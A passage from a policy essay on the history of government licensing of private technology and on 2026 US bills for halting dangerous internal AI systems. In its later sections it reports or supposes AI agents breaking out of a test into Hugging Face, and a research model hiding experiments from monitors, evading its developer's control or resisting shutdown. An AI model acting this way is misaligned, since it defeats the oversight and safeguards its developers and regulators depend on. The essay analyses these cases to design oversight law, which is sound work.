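According to Walker, Congress opened the industry mainly because it feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power. Companies had also complained that they couldn't make progress without access to secret technical data. But the same fear led two Democrats in Congress to introduce a bill in 1956 directing the commission to build six experimental power plants itself. The commission opposed the bill because it wanted private companies to build the plants, and the bill narrowly failed. In this case, the pressure for state ownership came from politicians who thought private industry was too slow, and the agency that issued the licences resisted it.

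Enthusiasm for nuclear power impaired the commission's judgment more than any wish to control the companies did. The commission had to build weapons, promote private reactors and make sure those reactors were safe. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an unusually advanced reactor within thirty miles of Detroit. The commission's own expert committee said it lacked the information to conclude that the reactor would be safe there, but the commission granted a construction permit anyway.

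Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moving weapons and research elsewhere, as the NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains. Safety requirements became much stricter, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Regulators approved no new power reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged utilities from applying. State ownership had shrunk while the burden of regulation grew. An industry can therefore build very little even when the law limits its regulator to safety.

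### The secrecy rule that stopped a private project

The atomic secrecy rules are the closest American precedent for government control of private research. An official usually has to classify government information before it becomes secret. Under the atomic energy acts, however, all data about nuclear weapons, and about producing fissionable material or using it for power, is "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule can apply as soon as a scientist has the idea, even at a private company.

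In the late 1960s, Keith Brueckner, a physicist in California, thought he had found a way to produce energy by using lasers to compress a tiny pellet of fuel until its atoms fused. The entrepreneur Keeve Siegel agreed to back him. When Brueckner told the government about the work in October 1969, officials ordered both men to suspend it immediately, according to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015). The officials thought the method was too close to the design of the hydrogen bomb, which was still secret.

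The officials had a reasonable case, because Brueckner had consulted for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953 and knew how the bomb worked. In Wellerstein (2008), *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, he accepted that this knowledge had probably influenced his design in some way.

Accounts of how the government treated Brueckner differ. He remembered a delay of only a few months before the head of the Atomic Energy Commission let the company proceed, and he thought the commission had been demanding but fair. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, noted that letters from the time give a different impression. He told Scienceline that officials threatened Brueckner with jail when Brueckner and Siegel persisted, and that Siegel leaked information to newspapers to put pressure on the government.

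The commission also had a competing interest, because its own Livermore laboratory had been working on laser fusion since 1960. In May 1972 the commission let a Livermore physicist, John Nuckolls, speak publicly about the subject for the first time, and that September he published a basic description of the method in *Nature*. These disclosures destroyed much of the advantage that Siegel's company had hoped to sell. Brueckner recalled being upset that Nuckolls could reveal things the commission had forbidden Brueckner to mention.

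By 1976 the company was working on laser fusion under a federal contract. Seven years earlier, it had been a private venture that officials ordered to stop. *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the company had done everything the contract required.

The company would probably have needed government money even if nobody had used the secrecy rule to tell it to stop. Brueckner's calculations had underestimated the laser energy he needed by a factor of about a thousand, and private investors lost interest. Siegel was asking Congress for support in 1975 when he had a fatal stroke.

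Some people want to copy the born-secret rule for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, regard the atomic energy laws as a ready precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, although they expect such a scheme to face serious free-speech objections. Classification can reach further into a company than a licence for training runs, because a licence covers an activity defined in advance, whereas a born-secret rule can cover an idea that nobody in government has thought of yet. The company may discover that its work is secret only after investing in it.

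### Cryptography: permission to sell, on conditions

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Americans could always write and use encryption software within the United States, but they needed a licence to export it. Until 1996 the State Department treated most encryption products as munitions. It consulted the National Security Agency before issuing licences. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it had an interest in foreigners using encryption it could break. Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list.

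The restrictions could be absurd. In 1994 the department told an engineer that he could export a textbook containing the source code of several encryption programs without a licence, but needed one to export a disk containing the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, sued the government in 1995. He argued that the licence requirement stopped him from teaching and publishing his academic work. As Mark and Scher recount, a district court agreed that the requirement violated his freedom of speech. A panel of the appeals court also ruled for him in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the new hearing. Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case, but the lawsuit continued until a judge dismissed it in 2003, after the government had said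 it would not enforce the remaining restrictions against Bernstein's work. His victory therefore never became a binding precedent.

For AI, the most interesting part of this history is a bargain the government offered companies. In late 1996, President Clinton moved export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which was slightly less strict. Companies could already export products with 40-bit keys fairly easily. For two years, they could also export products with 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as long to break by trying every possible key. In exchange, they had to commit to building "key recovery" into future products, so that a third party could give the authorities access to the key. The department would review their progress every six months.

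This is the clearest case of state control in the history of American cryptography policy. Officials used permission to export one product to influence the design of the next, without owning shares in the companies or having any legal power over what they sold at home. The restrictions affected domestic customers too, because some companies sold one weak version everywhere rather than maintain two. The damage outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened encryption designed for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

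But the bargain failed. Many companies made the promise, but few customers wanted products that could let someone else obtain their keys. The government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. From January 2000, companies could export ordinary retail encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review. People could also publish source code online by notifying the government, instead of getting its approval first.

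Several things happened at once, so it is hard to say which caused the retreat. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so American companies lost business while foreign governments and criminals could still protect their messages. More than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Bernstein's early victories suggested the government might lose in court. Software is also easy to copy, and once strong encryption was on foreign websites, a licence requirement in Washington couldn't remove it.

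A frontier training run is much easier to control, because it needs a large data centre and chips that few companies make. AI companies therefore can't count on technology to undermine a bad approval rule as it undermined this one. Although the government relaxed its regulations, it kept a general power to control technology exports, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a later version of that power against Anthropic.

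### Broadcasting: the licence as a threat

The US government licenses radio and television stations because two stations using the same frequency in the same place would interfere with each other. But the Communications Act of 1934 tells the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to grant licences according to "public interest, convenience, and necessity", which is a much wider test than interference. The act forbids censorship but doesn't define the public interest.

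The commission soon used this test to influence companies it didn't license. It had no direct power over the national networks that supplied stations with programmes, so in 1941 it announced that it would refuse licences to stations that signed certain contracts with them. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1943. NBC sold one of its two networks, which became ABC. The commission had a decent reason, since a few networks dominated American radio, but Congress had never explicitly told the commission to reorganize them.

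Politicians from both parties later found ways to use the system against their critics. From 1949 the commission's "fairness doctrine" required stations to present opposing views on controversial issues. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later admitted that Democrats had used the doctrine to harass right-wing broadcasters, hoping some would decide political programmes were too expensive. In September 1972, as the *Washington Post* investigated Watergate, President Nixon said on tape that the paper would have serious problems because its television stations needed to renew their licences. Within months, challengers had asked the FCC to take away the licences of the company's two Florida stations.

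The Post kept both stations, and nobody has proved that Nixon organized the challenges. But the threat of losing the licences still harmed the company. Katharine Graham, the Post's publisher, wrote in her memoir that the company spent more than a million dollars defending them and that its share price fell by more than half.

Over the next 25 years, federal control loosened. The FCC abolished the fairness doctrine in 1987. In 1996 Congress extended licences to eight years and told the commission to renew them unless a station had broken the rules seriously or repeatedly. Congress also stopped rivals from competing for a station's licence at renewal. These changes made it much harder to threaten a station with non-renewal.

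Broadcasters remained easier to pressure when they wanted to merge. A company that buys a broadcaster needs the FCC's approval to transfer the licences, and the commission applies the same vague public interest test with no binding deadline. In 2024, the film company Skydance agreed to merge with Paramount, the owner of CBS. Donald Trump sued CBS over how its programme *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, and many lawyers thought his case was weak. In early July 2025, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle the suit. Later that month, the FCC approved the merger by two votes to one, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity programmes.

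Paramount said the settlement had nothing to do with the merger. Even if that is true, the promise of an ombudsman was part of the FCC's review, and it gave the government some influence over how a news organization handled criticism of its journalism. An ombudsman also costs very little compared with a deal worth about $8 billion, and the bargaining formula discussed earlier predicts that companies will accept demands like this almost regardless of how strong their legal case is.

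In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, criticized remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC stations and needed FCC approval to buy a competitor for $6.2 billion, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar denied that the FCC had influenced its decision. After protests from viewers, performers and some Republicans, ABC brought Kimmel back within a week, and Nexstar's stations resumed his programme a few days later.

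The pressure continued in January 2026, when the FCC warned that talk shows might not qualify for an exemption from the rule that stations must offer rival election candidates equal time. The next month, the comedian Stephen Colbert said CBS's lawyers had told him he couldn't broadcast an interview with a Democratic Senate candidate. CBS said it had only given legal advice. Colbert put the interview on YouTube, which doesn't need a broadcast licence.

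The formal checks did little in these disputes. The commission had made no order about Kimmel or Colbert that a court could review, and the one Democratic commissioner could object but not win a vote. Publicity and competition did more, because viewers could see that Kimmel was missing and Colbert had another way to reach them. Neither would protect a research project that a company quietly dropped to please officials. Still, the government had gained only some influence over particular broadcasting decisions, not general control, since American broadcasters remained private companies that often criticized the president.

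### China's filing system

China requires companies to get official clearance before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules date from August 2023, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the main part of the system. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and complete a filing. Filing is much closer to seeking approval than giving notice, because a company can't launch the service until officials accept the filing.

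The grounds for approval are openly political, since services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce material that could undermine the state or the socialist system. Services must also avoid discrimination, protect personal information and respect intellectual property, which are common aims of AI regulation elsewhere. A technical standard issued in 2024 made these duties more specific by listing 31 kinds of risk and calling for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In tests using samples from the bank, at least 90 percent of a model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of questions from a separate set that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent from a set that it should answer.

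The last of these tests is sensible, because without it a company could satisfy the censors by making its model refuse almost all questions about politics. But the grounds are still broad despite the precise numbers, because officials decide which answers are acceptable. A Chinese company would have little chance of persuading a court that the regulator had misunderstood socialist values.

The regulator reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The system therefore didn't prevent many services from launching. The figures don't cover how many applications officials rejected, how long companies waited or what they changed to pass.

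China's generative AI rules largely exempt internal research. A draft from April 2023 covered the research and development of generative AI products as well as their use, but the final version exempted companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. On paper, China therefore has no general power to approve internal AI work like the one the Sanders and Casar bill would create in the United States.

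The release rules still affect training. A company that wants to offer its model to the public must use lawful data, and the 2024 standard required it to reject any source with more than 5 percent illegal or harmful material. A sensible company will follow these rules from the start instead of training a model it can't launch. Any strict release test could influence research in this way, even if the law exempts research.

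China also uses small shareholdings with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 percent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is a leading AI developer. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. TikTok has said that Chinese law required the arrangement for the subsidiary to get a news licence. If so, the licence requirement led to partial state ownership. But the licence was for news, and the purchase came two years before the generative AI rules. There is no public evidence that the government demands shares in exchange for accepting an AI filing.

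Chinese officials have other ways to influence internal research. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading AI company, to train its next model on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. DeepSeek had so many technical problems that it went back to American chips for training. If the report is accurate, then even without a licensing rule, officials tried to influence one of the most important decisions in a training run, and the attempt set the company back.

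According to an essay in the Cairo Review, Beijing would respond to a crisis with measures such as tighter licensing, mandatory government access and control over computing power before seizing a company. The essay predicts formal nationalization only if such measures failed, or if a company became both indispensable and impossible to manage.

### What made control grow or shrink?

| | US atomic energy after 1954 | US cryptography before 2000 | US broadcasting | China's generative AI rules |
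| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What needed permission | Building and running nuclear plants | Exporting encryption | Running a station or transferring its licence | Offering many AI services to the public |
| Grounds for refusal | Security, health and safety | National security and foreign policy | The "public interest" | Security and political content, among others |
| Who decided | A commission | The State Department, later Commerce | A commission | The internet regulator |
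| Who could review it | Courts, after a hearing | Courts, with important limits | Courts, if there was a formal decision | Courts with little independence |
| Direction of control | Less ownership, more safety regulation | Influence on product design, then retreat | Growth, retreat and renewed pressure | Narrower final rules, wide control by other means |

The political system probably explains the difference between China and the United States better than the wording of their licensing rules. The American standard of "public interest" is about as vague as China's "core socialist values". American broadcasters can still mock the president because independent courts, a competitive press and elections protect them. China's government had great power over private companies long before it regulated chatbots, and it would keep that power if it abolished the filing system.

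Within one country, politics can also change how officials use a law. In January 2025 the outgoing head of the FCC dismissed complaints against stations linked to ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox, arguing that the commission should not police speech for the president. Within a week Carr, the new head, had revived all of them except the one against the Fox station, although Congress had not changed the statute. People who trust the first officials to run an AI approval system should therefore also ask what the least trustworthy plausible successors could do with it.

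Legal design made some difference. In 1996 Congress limited the grounds for refusing to renew a broadcast licence. The limit worked for renewals, but companies also needed the commission's approval for mergers, where the grounds were still open, so officials who wanted concessions had more to gain from merger reviews. An AI law with strict rules for approving training runs could have the same weakness if the agency had broad discretion over emergency exemptions, changes of ownership or access to chips.

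Conflicts of interest also caused trouble. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors and had its own laser laboratory, and the NSA wanted encryption it could break. These interests gave officials a reason to decide wrongly even if none of them wanted power over companies for its own sake. Congress removed much of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict by splitting the agency, but took twenty years to do it.

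Economic competition encouraged both of the clearest retreats from strict control, the opening of atomic energy in 1954 and the relaxation of encryption controls around 2000. In each case, officials came to think strict control helped foreigners more than it protected the United States. Competition with China might eventually have the same effect on an AI approval regime. But in the 1950s some politicians responded to foreign competition by asking the government to build reactors itself, and today's equivalent would be a national AI project.

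## How narrow can the mandate be and still stop a dangerous internal system?

A law can tightly limit what officials may demand of an AI company and still let them stop a dangerous internal system. But they probably can't stop one in time if they must first prove that an attack or escape is imminent, because a system that speeds up research may become dangerous gradually. Most American proposals from 2026 either require such proof or apply only when a company releases a model.

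An agency's mandate is the set of purposes, grounds and remedies that the law limits it to. The "public interest" test in broadcasting was so open-ended that officials could use it against news programmes. The AI proposals are much more specific, but each leaves gaps.

### The parts of a mandate

| Part | Narrow choice | Broad choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Companies above fixed thresholds | Any company the agency names |
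| Which activities | Public release | Training, internal use and research as well |
| Which risks | A closed list, such as biological weapons | "National security" |
| What evidence | A finding by an outside evaluator, or an event that has already happened | The agency's own judgment |
| How imminent the harm is | About to happen | Possible at some point |
| Which remedies | Halting one use until the company repairs a fault | Any condition the agency considers useful |
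| If the agency misses its deadline | The company may go ahead | The company must keep waiting |

A law can cover few risks and still give officials broad power, or cover many and give them little. A short list of risks gives a company little protection if officials can act by asserting that one of them exists. A law that covers all internal work may still give officials little power if they can act only after someone outside the agency has found a specific fault.

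The evidence rule matters more for internal models than for released ones, because outsiders can't test an internal model themselves. A law that requires a lot of proof must therefore give someone enough access to collect it.

### Six proposals and their prospects

Two of the proposals are bipartisan House bills introduced on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create a system of reporting, outside evaluation and emergency orders under the Commerce Department. The Foundation for American Innovation says the bill grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

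Two more came from Anthropic, which published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a menu of policy options, in June and showed members of Congress a draft bill in October. OpenAI published the fifth, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in June. Khan (2026) presents the text with critical commentary in an annotated edition of the same title from the Institute for Security and Technology.

The sixth is a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. It had no published text in mid-September, when Stan (2026) summarized Reuters' reporting on it in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under the reported draft, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how much power to give the government. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and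 Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold.

None of the six was law when Americans voted in November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, when the House had about a week of work left before its election break. Hashim and colleagues still counted three serious bills on frontier models before Congress in early December, so the elections hadn't settled the question. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

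### Who and what the proposals cover

The published thresholds would catch only a handful of companies. Anthropic's June framework covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act sets its computing threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts both the original training run and later training that substantially changes the model. The AI Kill Switch Act instead covers any system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices.

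The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would apply to anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold. Its heaviest routine duties would apply more narrowly. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models and reviews its risk reports. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor described the bill as focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models", which is true of these routine duties.

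Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. This prevents the agency from gradually extending its power to smaller companies, but it also means missing smaller models that become dangerous later. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead have Homeland Security update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The department would have to consider factors such as the burden on small businesses and the potential to advance AI's uses in national security, but it could also consider anything else it found relevant.

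The FRONTIER Act most clearly covers companies' internal work, because an emergency order could suspend or restrict "development, deployment, or internal use". A large developer also could not build or operate a frontier model without filing an annual statement of its owners and contacts and paying a fee. The bill gives officials no power to reject a complete statement, so this requirement would not amount to a licence.

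The AI Kill Switch Act is ambiguous about unreleased models. It covers a company that operates a qualifying system, offers "such technology" to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. The government could answer that the company is covered because of the models it already sells, and that the Act then applies to all its sufficiently expensive systems. Both readings are plausible, which is a serious flaw in a bill introduced days after an unreleased model helped break into Hugging Face.

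### Which dangers count?

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways. It could give someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

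The definition excludes falls in a company's share price, so a market panic wouldn't count as a catastrophe. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the danger of the government's own lawful use of a model couldn't justify an emergency order.

Research automation is not on the bill's list, though it was on Anthropic's list in June, alongside biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. In October, CNA, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic's draft bill covered only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. If that report is complete, Anthropic dropped research automation as a ground for stopping a model, although a spokesperson told Reuters that the draft bill represented the June proposals.

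Omitting automated research matters less than it seems to, because in June Anthropic counted it only where it could accelerate or amplify the other three dangers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also treated it mainly as an amplifier. A lawyer could therefore still argue under the October bill that automated research was creating a risk of losing control. That argument is much harder to make, however, because the bill reportedly requires an imminent risk of catastrophe, while the June framework required a "significant" one.

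### How much proof, and how soon?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary must make a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", with the facts and main reasons behind it. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, but the harm itself could be further away. If a company's controls are weak today, the secretary might argue that a material risk of losing control already exists, even if nobody expects an escape this year.

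The company would reply that this makes the word "imminent" meaningless, since every existing risk is present. It could add that the power appears under a heading about emergencies. But courts usually follow a statute's own definition, so the secretary might win. The main limit in the bill would then be much looser than it appears. Congress could fix this by stating whether the harm itself must be near, and how near.

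The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act only after an incident, not on a prediction of harm. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires the homeland security secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred". The incident needn't be a catastrophe. It could be unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage, but it could also be interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or a system pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. Many ordinary software failures might fit that last description, so officials might not have to wait long for a qualifying incident.

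The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so that companies aren't punished for provoking bad behaviour in a laboratory. That exclusion is sensible, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably ended when the agents left that environment. It has no such definition for "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had at least a reasonable argument that the power didn't apply.

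Anthropic's June framework would limit the evidence in a different way. Under one of its suggested safeguards, an agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. It could seek a remedy only for one of four violations:

- The company hasn't completed and published its required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
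- The company's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

Three of these concern the quality of the process, so an agency could act because a secretive company had kept the evaluator out, without having to prove that the company's model was dangerous. This is a good rule for internal systems, where the government often can't know what it is missing. But if a qualified evaluator with full access finds no significant risk, the government's experts can't overrule that finding, even if they are right to disagree.

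### Remedies and deadlines

The FRONTIER Act offers the most flexible remedies that clearly cover internal use. The commerce secretary could stop all work on a model, prohibit its use for one purpose, block certain people's access, or allow a use only with specified safeguards in place. Orders would also cover modified copies and later models trained substantially on the restricted one. Otherwise, a company might use the restricted model to train a successor and continue with that. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

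That flexibility is useful for safety, but it could also serve political ends. An order restricting "particular purposes" could block experiments that give a model control of its own training, or a line of research that officials dislike. The secretary would have to tie either order, in writing, to a catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't list any conditions that the secretary may never impose.

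Anthropic's June framework has milder remedies: fines, bans on deploying more models until a company corrects its violations and, in extreme cases, limits on the use of models already deployed. Under Anthropic's October bill, only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a judge (see the next section). CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

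Both bills are meant to stop officials from going around them. The October draft reportedly bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But that rule depends on the government's reason for the restriction. The letter that shut down Fable 5 in June gave no reason, and a company that received a similar letter would have to persuade a court that imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the government's actual reason.

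The proposals also differ on what happens when the agency misses its deadline. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but only to recommend improvements. If it doesn't finish by a fixed deadline, the company may release the model without penalty. If the center can evaluate two models a month and five arrive at once, each with a 30-day limit, three could be released without a completed evaluation. Khan points out that the rule is weakest when the agency is busiest, and suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead of treating a missed deadline as permission.

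A limited extension is probably the better choice for a release, but it doesn't help with internal systems, because OpenAI's plan would let companies use them without waiting for an evaluation.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order against a company expires if the secretary takes no further action. The secretary can issue this order before making a full finding, and it takes effect immediately but lasts at most 45 days. If the company asks for a hearing on day 10, the secretary has until day 40 to decide, and then only five more days to issue a final order. The secretary cannot issue a final order without first making that decision, and cannot issue a similar provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

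Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. The department then has five days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. The order has no end date, and disobeying it could cost $20 million a day. A company might therefore lose its appeal because nobody at the department had read it. That is hard to justify even in an emergency, since the bill could require officials to answer while the order stays in place.

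### An invented case

Imagine a large American company with an unreleased model that does most of its AI research. The model proposes experiments, writes the code and helps to train its successor. Progress is twice as fast as before, and staff can no longer check most of the work. Tests show no plan to escape and no imminent attack, but an independent evaluator thinks there is a significant risk that within a year or two the company will be running systems it can't control.

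| Proposal | Who could stop the internal use? | On what ground? | How soon? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, perhaps through a court | The evaluator's finding, if internal use counts as deployment | After the evaluation, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Anthropic's October bill | A judge, if Commerce asks | None, because no listed danger is imminent | Not yet |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | None, unless a present risk of a later loss of control is enough | At once, if it is enough |
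| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | None until an incident occurs | At once after an incident, if the law covers unreleased models |
| Senate draft | Nobody, as reported | It concerns releases | Not before release |
| OpenAI's framework | Nobody | The evaluator can only advise | Never |

Anthropic's June framework comes closest to a clear answer, because it lists automated research and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. It also refers to models that a company "deploys internally", so the evaluator's finding about models "as deployed" could reasonably include this one. The agency could then ask for limits on the model's use. But the framework is not a bill, and a legislator could easily turn it into a law that covers only releases.

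The FRONTIER Act would at least alert the government to the problem. The company would have to summarize the risks of its internal use every three months, and its evaluator would report at least every six months. If new capabilities invalidated an earlier favourable report, the evaluator would have seven days to notify the department. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time to follow a significant change in risk.

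The company might still refuse the evaluator's advice. It would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the evaluator would have another week to say whether that was enough. The penalties are for failing to hire the evaluator, give it access or answer its reports. The bill doesn't clearly penalize a company that answers on time but changes nothing, although the department's later rules might.

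The government could also hold the company to its own promises, because the bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, including in decisions about internal use. If this company had promised to pause research automation when its staff could no longer check the results, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the promise. A cautious company that made this promise would therefore be easier to stop than a careless one that didn't, unless the department's minimum requirements forced every company to make a similar promise.

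The answers change a lot with one small change in the facts, if the model hides part of an experiment from the company's monitoring system. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, that is already an incident, so Homeland Security could order a shutdown the same day if the law covers the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report the deception within 72 hours if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the commerce secretary would still need to find an imminent catastrophic risk before intervening. Under the October bill, Commerce could argue that the model was evading control, but would also have to show that more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage could soon follow.

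### Too late or too broad?

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the FRONTIER Act, argues that the Act's trigger comes too late and that the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". A model's escape from its test environment would probably have to be reported to the government even if it had harmed nobody, but an order would require a much larger risk.

Research automation makes that gap more worrying. If it doubled the pace of research, a company would make six months of ordinary progress between quarterly summaries and a year of it between half-yearly evaluations. The model officials had read about might no longer be the one in use. Stopping the work might also do less good by then, because the system could already have helped design its successors and the software that monitors them.

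The opposite objection is that any ground broad enough to cover the invented case would soon cover every leading company. If AI keeps taking over research as quickly as Anthropic's figures suggest, "automates most of its research" will describe how AI companies work. An agency that could stop any company on that ground would have permanent leverage over all of them, without needing a pretext. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes an even broader ground. Sanders and Casar's planned ban on superintelligence would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", and officials could argue for a long time about whether a good research system met that definition.

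An example with invented figures illustrates the disagreement. Suppose officials are equally worried about 100 internal systems, two of which would eventually cause a catastrophe. A broad rule lets them stop all 100, which prevents both catastrophes but also halts 98 harmless projects. A narrow rule requires them to wait for signs of imminent harm. They stop only one of the dangerous systems in time, and they also stop three harmless ones by mistake.

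The broad rule therefore prevents one more catastrophe but makes 95 more mistaken stops. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the broad rule is better as long as each mistaken stop costs less than about $10.5 billion. That is a lot for one stop to cost, so the example seems to favour the broad rule. But it leaves out the concessions officials could obtain from all 100 companies while deciding whether to stop them. It also assumes that one of the two dangerous systems gives no useful warning. If both gave useful warning, the narrow rule would prevent both catastrophes, and the broad rule's 95 extra stops would achieve nothing.

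The disagreement is partly about whether dangerous systems will show warning signs in time to be stopped. Existing models scheme incompetently, which suggests that developers may see failed attempts before any succeed, but nobody knows whether that will last. A company that can no longer check most of its system's work is also the most likely to miss those signs.

### Would disclosure be enough?

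Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that also supports the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed a less intrusive rule in late October. The rule would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

A separate duty to disclose how much research a company has automated would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act. The Act's quarterly summaries concern catastrophic risks from internal use, so a company that saw no such risk might write very little about its automation. The separate duty would apply regardless of the company's opinion of the danger. OpenAI also wants companies to share measurements of AI's contribution to its own improvement, and outside assessors to check them periodically.

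Khan objects that there is no agreed way to measure this, and that whoever chooses the measure will in effect decide what counts as dangerous. A rule could avoid some of the problem by requiring companies to report plain facts instead of a single score, such as whether the system can change the code that trains its successor, which of its decisions a person reviews, and how much computing power it can use without permission. A company could still give misleading answers, but an evaluator could check them against the company's records.

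In the invented case, disclosure alone would not let officials stop the research. They would learn about it months earlier and could ask the company to slow down, but the company could refuse. They might also use the information to apply informal pressure, as the administration did before the release of GPT-5.6. But because the company would not need a permit, officials couldn't delay its research by failing to answer an application. Disclosure is therefore a good first step if the main problem is that officials don't know what companies are developing. If they already know about the danger but lack legal grounds to act, disclosure only lets them monitor the research.

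### Acting on missing safeguards

A law could cover the gap between disclosure and an emergency order by letting officials act when a company lacks a specific safeguard. For example, Congress might require that a person approve any change an AI system makes to its successor's training, that the system be unable to switch off its monitors, and that staff be able to shut it down. If an independent evaluator found one of these safeguards missing and the company didn't fix the problem by a set deadline, the government could seek to halt the affected use until the company did.

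In the invented case, the evaluator would report that staff could no longer check changes to the successor's training. The company could restore the checks, perhaps by slowing down, or lose permission to use the model for that work. Its other research could continue. Officials wouldn't need to forecast a catastrophe to withdraw permission. They also couldn't demand a different customer or a change in the model's political answers, because neither would restore the checks.

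Parts of this approach already exist. Anthropic's June framework treats a poor evaluation as a violation in its own right, and the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary write orders in terms of missing safeguards, though only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress should not borrow the Act's general standard for evaluators, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, as a ground for stopping work. Honest people could disagree completely about that for the same model, so an official could use the standard to justify almost any decision.

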